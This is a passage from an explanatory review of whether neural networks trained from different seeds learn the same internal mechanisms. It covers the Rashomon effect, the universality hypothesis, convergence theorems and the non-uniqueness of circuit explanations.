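The same work shows that networks can score almost the same on one test while relying on different cues. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on data in which 60% of the images had a box and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 75.7% on images without boxes, but only 23.6% when boxes appeared in random positions. A method that deliberately pushed the weights across a barrier gave 74.1% without boxes and 73.4% with randomly placed ones.

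The networks differed in their training data or training method, not only by chance, so this did not test underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Lubana and colleagues also define "mechanism" by behaviour, calling two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance intact. Like model reliance, this criterion shows which properties of the input matter but not how a network processes them.

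### Chance differences and deliberate ones

Changing the seed usually changes several things at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the effects of the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, as well as pools in which all three varied. From each pool they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of up to three percentage points of the best.

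On CIFAR-10, the networks were about 86% accurate, with a standard deviation under half a percentage point. For up to half of the test images, at least two of the good networks gave different labels. A typical pair disagrees on far fewer images, since two networks with 14% error can differ on at most 28% of them. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, the share of images on which at least two networks disagreed was usually below 20%.

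On three datasets of tabular measurements, the initial weights mattered most. Varying them often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the data order or dropout, but those networks disagreed more, so the number of good models does not reliably indicate how varied they are. Apicella and colleagues also compared attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to an answer, for pairs of networks that gave the same answer. The attributions overlapped least when the initial weights varied. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove the networks have different causal mechanisms, and attribution methods can give different results even for a single network.

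Random retraining may also miss many equally accurate networks that differ inside. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such networks deliberately in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties with human names, such as stripes or paws, and then uses only these predictions to choose a category. Feng and colleagues trained ten such models together. The training objective penalised the worst model's errors on both categories and concepts, and rewarded different patterns of concept predictions across the models. A model counted as equally good if its combined error rate was at most 0.03 above that of a reference model, or about 1.5 percentage points each for categories and concepts.

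All ten models met this standard on three main datasets. To recognise a beaver, one model relied mostly on the absence of features such as stripes and flight, while another also used chewing teeth and small size. Feng and colleagues listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the distinct ones across the lists. The new method gave 59 on a dataset of animals and 61 on CIFAR-10, compared with 43 and 36 for models trained separately from different seeds. For the bobcat and the leopard, which are easily confused, the average similarity between models' concept predictions was 0.16 with the new method and 0.85 with different seeds, where 1 means that the predictions are proportional.

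So networks with quite different intermediate steps can be equally accurate, but ordinary training tended to produce similar networks. This gives some support to both views, although models trained from different seeds were similar partly because they all learned from the same concept labels, which a language model does not get for its internal features.

### Whether larger models vary less

Models that predicted text perfectly would all give the same probabilities, but improving accuracy short of that doesn't necessarily make models more alike in every respect. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50, and its copies disagreed less often. But their accuracy varied more than that of ResNet-50's copies on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet, even though all the BiT copies shared a pretraining run.

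Fine-tuning can even be less stable for a larger model than for a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Excluding variation due to the choice of test examples, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points for the base model and 2.08 for the large one. Many of the runs were therefore not equally good even in ordinary performance. Stability also depends on the task. With five seeds per task, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found variances in accuracy that correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another, and suggested that larger datasets or simpler decisions made some tasks more stable.

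Repeating the whole of pretraining is a better test, but it is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

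Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds per size from the same collection and compared the probabilities the models gave every possible next token. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then moved sharply apart as they began to use context, even though loss kept falling at every size. Later the larger models slowly converged again, though faster than smaller ones. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they ended further apart than before training.

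These results suggest that larger models agree more on ordinary text, at least up to 410 million parameters. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that models trained from three seeds averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks, with a wider spread of 1.6 points on a test of grammar. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. The strongest current models are far larger, and it is not known how much they would vary between seeds, especially under stress tests.

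## The view that networks converge: the universality hypothesis

Most of the retraining experiments compared networks' outputs, or which inputs affected those outputs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made a first attempt at comparing what networks learn internally. They trained four networks on ImageNet, varying only the random initial weights. The design closely followed AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, in which each neuron applies the same small filter at every position in the image. The four networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%.

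### Matching neurons between networks

Because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, Li and colleagues had to search for each neuron's match in another network. They ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and correlated the activations of each neuron in one network with those of every neuron in the same layer of another. They then matched each neuron with the one it correlated with most highly, even if another neuron had the same match. In a stricter version, no two neurons could share a match.

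The best pairs had correlations near 1, and the images that activated them most strongly looked alike. The worst-matched neurons had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their best partner. The share of neurons with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

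An unmatched neuron need not mean an unmatched feature. Suppose that one network has two uncorrelated neurons, a₁ and a₂, with equal variance, and that another network has

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

Each b has a correlation of only about 0.71 in absolute value with each a, yet the two pairs carry the same information, because each member of one pair is a weighted sum of the members of the other. The networks share a plane in activation space but use different axes for it. Li and colleagues also suggested that networks may have different numbers of neurons for the same thing. If one has six neurons for faces and the other has five, strict matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

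They therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons predicted a neuron nearly as well as all of them did, and in the second layer an average of 2.5 did. In the three later layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, for reasons Li and colleagues did not fully understand. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that the networks share small subspaces (such as the plane above) but not the individual neurons that span them.

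Later work found more agreement in the deeper layers than earlier work had. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared dozens of vision models. For convolutional networks that differed only in their seed, alignment fell with depth but stayed above 0.5 when the comparison allowed a linear map between the layers. Rotations and reflections alone aligned the layers almost as well as arbitrary linear maps.

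Whether individual neurons match is less settled. Kapoor and colleagues found that one-to-one matching worked better than chance, and that rotating one network's axes at random made it worse. In a ResNet-50, the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.79 across layers before the rotation and from 0.14 to 0.74 after it. They also found that training improved the match. But Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that the neurons of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match. The two studies used different networks, images and measures, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflict.

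### The claim in *Zoom In*

Correlations can show that two neurons behave alike without showing what either detects. Olah and colleagues started instead from neurons they had studied closely. The last of the three claims in their paper *Zoom In* was the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

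Their argument began with the widely accepted point that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural photographs learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising if the same ones formed in different networks. And if several layers contain the same features across networks, one might expect the connections between those layers to be similar too.

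The evidence came from two families of neurons. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries, and each one responds most strongly to a different orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that helps to find an object's edge against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues showed both families in four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported seeing a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, rather than on ImageNet.

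The high-low frequency detectors are arguably the better evidence. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, so researchers had reason to look for them. Nobody had predicted the high-low frequency detectors, which makes their recurrence harder to attribute to researchers finding what they expected.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and said they had not yet done enough comparative work to give confident answers. They also explained that correlations like those of Li and colleagues could not settle the matter, because different features can be highly correlated. For example, most pictures that activate a detector for fur texture would also activate a detector for dogs' bodies, and vice versa. A proper test would first establish what several features are and then show that those same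 features form in many models.

Testing whether circuits are universal would also require comparing weights. In InceptionV1, a curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors with similar orientations, arranged along the curve, and negative weights from those with opposing orientations. If this circuit were universal, the corresponding neurons in VGG19 would have to be connected by the same pattern of weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that evidence from two families of low-level visual features couldn't show whether such recurrence was typical or exceptional.

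They suggested that discovering an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks and then finding it in brains would be extremely strong evidence of universality. It would show that convergence extends well beyond networks that share a design and a training set. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues thought of circuits research as a kind of cell biology for neural networks. They suggested that if every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on studying cells in general and concentrate on a few important species.

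Olah and colleagues argued that if universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over between models. They thought circuits research could survive even if universality were false, because researchers could still work out how an individual network computes its answers.

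Whether the hypothesis holds also affects which networks are worth studying. Brown and colleagues observe that much of mechanistic interpretability has relied on universality to justify work on toy models, in the hope that the findings will carry over to larger ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the hypothesis is false, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but should put more effort into automated methods that can interpret the important models directly.

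### Strong and weak universality

"Analogous" can mean quite different things, and Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two of them. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles, but that each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

A periodic table of features could still exist under weak universality. It would list all the features that networks may use for a task, and each network would contain some of them. Chughtai and colleagues favoured this possibility after studying small networks trained on a family of mathematical tasks. If they are right, researchers who had explained one network would know what to look for in the next, but they would still have to check which features it contained.

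In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) described a different pair of extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, networks that perform equally well have completely incompatible internals, even if they differ only in their initial weights. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Better networks learn better versions of them, so a weak network should improve if it is given a stronger network's representations.

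To test this, Bansal and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, training only a simple connecting layer between them. When the networks differed in their initial weights, the combined network's error was at most about three percentage points higher. Early layers with random weights did much worse, so the connecting layer wasn't the main reason for the low error. Early layers from a network trained on more data could also improve a weaker network, as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts.

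These results are hard to reconcile with the snowflakes scenario, but they don't establish strong universality. They show that one network's later layers can use the output of another's early layers after a simple conversion. The two networks' early layers might still compute their outputs through different circuits.

### Why networks might converge

The most obvious reason for networks to converge is that they learn from similar data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that no learning method can generalise well on completely arbitrary data, so the methods that work must exploit structure in the data. Photographs of different subjects have similar statistics, with edges and patterns at many scales. In many languages, word frequencies follow the same steep curve, with a few very common words and many rare ones. This shared structure is also a proposed explanation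 for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that representations become more alike as models improve.

A second reason is that demanding tasks may have few good solutions. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of this idea in *Contravariance Theory*. Their first theorem concerns two networks whose activations match, up to a linear map, in two neighbouring layers. If the task uses every neuron in the earlier layer, the neurons there must match one by one, apart from their scale.

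The earlier example with a₁ and a₂ shows why. If both networks now set negative values to zero before passing them on, the first network's results bend where a₁ = 0 or a₂ = 0. The second network's results bend where b₁ = 0 or b₂ = 0, which are the lines a₁ = −a₂ and a₁ = a₂. No weighted sum of functions that bend only along the first two lines can bend along the other two. So if the next layer uses all these neurons, no linear map can turn one network's activations there into the other's. Networks that do match in both layers must therefore use the same axes.

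The theorem gives a lower limit on the share of neurons that match:

share matched ≥ m(ε) / d

Here d is the number of neurons in the layer, and m(ε) is the smallest number of neurons that must act nonlinearly for a network of this design to reach a loss of ε. If a task needs 80 such neurons and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must match. If the layer has 1,000, the guaranteed share falls to 8%.

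A second theorem makes a weaker assumption. If two networks match up to a linear map in their last compared layer, and neither has redundant neurons in the layers before it, those earlier layers must match neuron by neuron, except for a vanishingly small set of weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but they leave open whether real networks are minimal. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small give some reason to doubt it. They take over when a researcher knocks out the regular name movers, which suggests that trained networks can have redundant parts.

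Shared architecture is a third reason. A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, so a detector that works in one corner works everywhere. The step that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes each neuron's axis special. Transformers also have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Nothing comparable singles out the residual stream's axes, so Yamins and Nayebi's neuron-by-neuron result doesn't apply to it. Kapoor and colleagues compared vision transformers trained from different seeds and found similar representations but no shared axes.

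Kapoor and colleagues also checked when convergence happens. In their vision networks, nearly all of it happened during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. In language models with 160 million parameters, convergence peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined slightly, though the models kept improving up to 300 billion. The researchers argue that shared data, architecture and early training therefore matter more than the scarcity of good final solutions. This is a serious problem for the hard-task explanation, but it isn't decisive, because one pass through ImageNet already includes over a million images, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes.

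### The preference of gradient descent

Even if many good solutions exist, training may reach only some of them. The clearest demonstration is a proof about deep linear networks, which Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in detail in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. These networks only multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. Such a network can stretch some directions in a hidden layer and shrink them back in the next layer without changing the output. So infinitely many solutions have the lowest possible loss, and almost all pairs of them have different representations.

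Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Ziyin and Chuang approximate the effect of these noisy steps by adding a term to the loss:

average loss + η × average squared gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the loss on a single example responds to changes in the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Among solutions with equal loss, training then favours the one with the smallest average squared gradient.

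The smallest case is a network with two weights that computes w₂·w₁·x, where the right answer is x plus some noise. All weights with w₁w₂ = 1 give the same loss, but the squared gradient is proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 if both weights are 1, and 100.01 if they are 10 and 0.1, so the added term favours the balanced solution.

In larger networks, the same pressure determines how much each direction in a hidden layer is stretched relative to the others. Ziyin and Chuang prove that two networks of different widths and depths, trained on differently transformed versions of the same data, end up with the same representation in every layer, apart from rotation and overall scale. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, also reports an experiment in which two separately trained six-layer networks came to match at every pair of layers.

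The proof shows that convergence doesn't require a unique best solution, so a large Rashomon set is compatible with universality. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that ordinary training from different seeds gave more similar networks than deliberately searching for different ones. But the proof covers linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that make deep learning powerful. The networks also match only up to a rotation, so the result doesn't determine what individual neurons do. The proof also requires errors that don't depend on the input, a condition language models presumably violate, since some words are much easier to predict than others. Ziyin and Chuang themselves list at least six ways the perfect match can fail.

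### What each form predicts

Suppose researchers have fully explained one network and then train another with the same design and data but a new seed. The table lists what they should find. It is partly based on the predictions that Chughtai and colleagues drew from strong universality before testing it.

| In the new network | Strong universality | Weak universality | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
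| Features | The same ones | A selection from a common family | Many from outside any common family |
| Number of features used for the task | The same | May vary | May vary |
| Order in which they form | The same, probably simpler ones first | May vary | May vary |
| Circuits | The same connections between the same features | Different versions of a common algorithm | Unrelated algorithms |
| Use of the first explanation | Applies as it stands | Shows what to look for | Little help |

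Retraining a network with a new random seed is the fairest test of strong universality, because the claim covers only models trained in similar ways. Differences between AlexNet and a ResNet would be weaker evidence against it. The claim is about all similarly trained models, so two well-understood runs with different features would refute it. Finding curve detectors in many networks would be consistent with both forms of universality. The unmatched neurons that Li and colleagues found do not alone refute the strong form, because a feature can be a direction that no single neuron represents.

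The similarity between trained networks also has to be compared with the similarity between untrained ones. Two untrained networks with the same design already have somewhat similar early layers, because those layers do little more than pass on the input. In the experiments of Kapoor and colleagues, training raised the average alignment by about 145% in the first half of the network and 494% in the second. The later layers therefore show better what training contributes.

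Weak universality is harder to refute, because almost any two networks have something in common if one describes them loosely enough. For example, Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks both check a list for missing or repeated numbers, which one could call their shared principle. Weak universality is informative only if researchers say in advance which features and algorithms belong to the family, and how much two networks may differ before they count as using different mechanisms.

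## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

### Models that exist and models that training finds

The two views need not contradict each other, because a Rashomon set can include models that no training run would find, while the universality hypothesis covers only the networks that training reaches. Suppose that half the good networks in a class solve a task by sorting and half by counting, but training produces a network that counts from every seed. The Rashomon set then contains two different mechanisms, and universality still holds.

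The views conflict if ordinary training produces both kinds of network. If nine seeds in ten led to a counting network and one in ten to a sorting network, strong universality would be false, even though most pairs of trained networks would share a mechanism. Only ordinary training runs can provide evidence about this. Sun and Toneva's networks can't, because Sun and Toneva trained them to respond to interventions as hand-written sorting and counting procedures would.

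Two different mechanisms can both solve a task perfectly. Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and let the right answer be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Writing [z]₊ for z with negative values set to zero, here are two small networks that do this:

comparing: [x₁ − x₂]₊ + [x₂ − x₁]₊

adding: [x₁ + x₂]₊ − 2·[x₁ + x₂ − 1]₊

The comparing network and the adding network each have two hidden units, the neurons between the input and the output. The comparing network has one unit for each way the inputs can differ. The adding network counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. Both networks output 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, so both belong to the Rashomon set however small the tolerance.

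### Reordering the hidden units

Other good networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. The order doesn't affect the output, because each layer receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

For example, [x]₊ + [−x]₊ is the absolute value of x. Its two units have incoming weights 1 and −1, and swapping them gives a network with weights −1 and 1. Both networks compute the same thing in the same way, but averaging their weights makes both incoming weights 0, so the resulting network always outputs 0. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor measure of how differently they work, unless their units are matched first.

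The attention heads in a layer add their outputs to a common total, so their numbering is arbitrary too. There are (12!)¹², or about 10¹⁰⁴, ways to renumber the heads of GPT-2 small within their layers. If another training run had its name mover heads at the same numbers, it would be a coincidence. A head's layer can matter, though, because later layers use the output of earlier ones.

### The search for a shared skeleton

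In *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) made an early attempt to identify what good networks have in common despite their many differences. They started from a disputed conjecture that when a network has many more weights than it needs, all the best weight settings form one connected ridge, along which one can move in small steps without raising the loss. They argued that a network's mechanism can't change radically along such a path, because each step is small and the network works equally well throughout. All the networks on the ridge should therefore share a skeleton, meaning the weights and neurons whose removal would damage performance.

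Udell and colleagues looked for the skeleton by training two networks on CIFAR-10, then training them further with a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They then deleted the smallest weights, which hardly affected accuracy. Two identical skeletons would respond identically to any image, so they showed the pruned networks handwritten digits, which neither had seen in training. The similarity of the networks' predictions was generally above 0.6 out of 1, but there was no sign that pruning made them more alike.

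This result, from a week-and-a-half project on two networks, is evidence against identical skeletons. It doesn't rule out a shared algorithm, because small differences in weights can change how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

The argument itself also has a gap. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner suggested that a network's unused neurons could gradually turn into an entirely different model, which could then take over smoothly from the original. The comparing and adding networks show that this is possible. Consider a network that contains both and outputs

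(1 − t)·comparing + t·adding

The output is exactly right for every t, so the loss stays the same as t moves from 0 to 1. The network compares its inputs at one end and adds them at the other. Udell and colleagues had considered such cases but doubted that a fully trained network would keep a second skeleton in reserve. In this example, however, the loss is already zero for every t, so training cannot reduce it by removing either half. Steiner accepted that ordinary training would rarely produce the mixtures in between, but this is again a claim about which networks training finds, not which networks exist.

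### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways a mechanism in one model may correspond to a mechanism in another. The examples here use the heads from the indirect-object task.

| Correspondence | What the models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Every model has heads that copy names |
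| Positional | Where the parts are | These heads are about two-thirds of the way through the layers |
| Developmental | When the parts form | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | How the parts interact with others | They come after the heads that detect a repeated name |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space |

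Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum, and probably the only kind strictly necessary. Matches of the other kinds make it more plausible that two circuits are the same, and mismatches can be informative. "Functional" here refers to the job of a component, not to the input–output function of the whole network. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks do the same job overall, but their parts do different jobs.

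How much needs to match also depends on the aim of the research. Trott calls research idiographic if it describes an individual case, such as the circuit in GPT-2 small, and nomothetic if it makes claims about a population, such as all transformers trained on English text. A list of head numbers may be enough for an idiographic claim. A nomothetic claim requires a definition of the population and a sample that represents it. Trott points out that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers mostly build models for their own purposes.

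Trott tested two of the five correspondences, developmental and positional, on a simple case, attention heads that attend to the previous token. Such heads help predict text, so we would expect many models to have them. The experiment used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size and 16 checkpoints (copies saved during training) per run. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that tokens gave to the token just before them in sentences from ten English stories. Trott used the highest value in each model to measure how far such a head had developed.

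In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance across all models and checkpoints. The curves of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak.

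Trott describes the heads as systematic in when they appear but not in where. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

These results show that at least one simple kind of head recurs across seeds, although Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. The R² is high partly because every model started with little attention to the previous token and ended with much more. Few checkpoints fall after step 1,000, so Trott could also have missed later differences in timing.

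### Comparing networks without explaining them

Trott's approach requires researchers to know which parts to compare. Sun and Toneva developed a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without first explaining either one. In their terms, an interpretation is a high-level account of how a network performs a task, and an implementation is any network that fits that account. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

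Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva approximate the test with an algorithm called Congruity. For two networks A and B, it works as follows:

1. Find components of A that don't affect its performance on the task and change what they do. The altered copy, A*, should still have A's mechanism. Make B* from B in the same way.
2. Run all the networks on the same inputs and record their representations.
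3. Measure the distance between two networks by finding how well a linear map can turn each one's representations into the other's. The distance is the larger of the two errors.
4. Give one point if A is at least as close to A* as to B, and one point if B is at least as close to B* as to A.
5. Repeat this with new alterations and calculate the average number of points, s. The congruity of A and B is 1 − |s − 1|.

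If the two networks have clearly different mechanisms, each is always closer to its own altered copy than to the other network, so the average is 2 points and the congruity is 0. If they have the same mechanism, B should be closer to A than A* is about half the time, and vice versa, so the average is 1 point and the congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on the 100 variants of each of their six sorting and counting procedures, where they knew the right answer. These networks had two to six layers and widely varying widths. Congruity was high between variants of the same procedure, averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between the sorting and the counting procedures. The sorting procedures differ in what they do after sorting. For instance, one checks that odd and even numbers alternate, while another checks that the gaps between neighbouring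 numbers are all equal. The intermediate score of 0.43 fits procedures that are the same at one level of description and different at a finer one.

Sun and Toneva then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on the indirect-object task. They made ten altered copies of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with outputs from sentences in which the names were swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found similar circuits within each family and different ones between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that studying the 160-million-parameter Pythia could explain how the 2.8-billion-parameter version does this task.

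The result is promising, but the two families also differ in their training data and design, which could affect their representations even if their circuits were the same. How to interpret mid-range scores is also unclear. Within GPT-2, congruity between predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech was 0.48, slightly higher than the average congruity between two ways of sorting.

Sun and Toneva also proved limits on what similar representations can show. In outline, one of their results is

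distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + error terms

The quantity κ, called interpretive compression, is the largest difference between any two networks that fit an interpretation. A vague interpretation fits very different networks, so its κ is large. The result then guarantees little about whether two networks' mechanisms match, even if their representations are almost identical.

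### Several explanations of one network

Congruity compares groups of networks rather than single circuits, because even one fixed network may have no unique explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the permitted evidence. Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations in mechanistic interpretability are generally not identifiable.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false, so that they could check every candidate explanation. They tried finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then working out its algorithm, and they also tried proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. A network could have several circuits that made no errors, a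 circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the intervention tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

The comparing and adding networks are small enough to show how this happens. Their four hidden units can be combined into one network that adds the two outputs and returns 1 if the total is above ½. Of the 16 subsets of these units, six still give the correct answer for every input when the other units are set to zero. Two of these six circuits, the comparing pair and the adding pair, contain no unnecessary units, and they share no units and use different algorithms.

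Removing one unit at a time doesn't distinguish between them. Removing either comparing unit or the first adding unit leaves every answer correct. Removing the second adding unit causes a mistake, but this doesn't show that the unit is essential, because the comparing pair works without it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a stricter test can solve the problem of parallel pathways by also requiring an explanation to predict the effect of intervening on each component separately. In the four-unit network, removing the unit [x₁ − x₂]₊ lowers the total for the input 10 from 2 to 1. An explanation that mentions only the adding pair doesn't predict this change, and one that mentions only the comparing pair misses the effects of the adding units. Only an explanation with all four units passes. It is more complex than either pair, but it correctly describes a network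 that does the task in two ways at once.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* followed up on this work by studying when several equivalent circuits arise, again using small networks and Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so pruning or penalising weights is not a reliable way to get a single explanation. Task complexity was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

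Language models are much wider than these networks, so the problem could be worse for them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different components but interchangeable functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a model can have several faithful circuits for the same task that overlap little. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits. Even 40 connections have more than a trillion subsets, so many subsets must contribute almost the same total to the output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these totals don't change the prediction.

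Circuits that differ in their components may also differ in what they do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how a behaviour was analysed, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs instead, which may explain the different outcome. In either case, comparing components isn't enough to show whether two circuits are equivalent.

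Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how often different neurons can produce the same effect in three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that link two facts, such as the hero of *The Lion King* (Simba) and that character's enemy (Scar). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question. In this example, the simpler question's answer was "Simba", and the replacement made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The method worked in 28 of 32 cases, whereas replacing 12 random neurons never worked.

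Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such alternatives were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. There could be more alternatives, because the search covered only 12 neurons at a time. The experiment shows which neurons can change an answer, but it does not recover the complete circuit.

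Which neurons count as part of a circuit also depends on the intervention used to test them. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important, because setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. But giving them the values they had for questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, not information about the particular city.

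This makes comparisons between networks less reliable. Suppose one researcher finds the adding pair in the four-unit network, and another finds the comparing pair in a second network that has no other units. They would conclude that the networks work differently, even though the first also contains the comparing pair. If the first researcher had found the comparing pair instead, they would have concluded that the networks work alike and missed the adding pair. A difference between two networks' circuits is therefore informative only if it is larger than the differences between circuits that the same method finds in one network.

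### How loose a description can be

The opposite worry is that a loose enough description makes any two networks the same, and Sun and Toneva proved that this happens if one may choose any level of description. Two networks that give the same outputs are identical if one describes each as a single step from input to output. One can also build a third network that runs both in parallel and averages their outputs, as the mixture of comparing and adding does at t = ½. Each of the two is then a valid description of the third. So unless the level of description is fixed, two networks have the same mechanism whenever they have the same input–output function.

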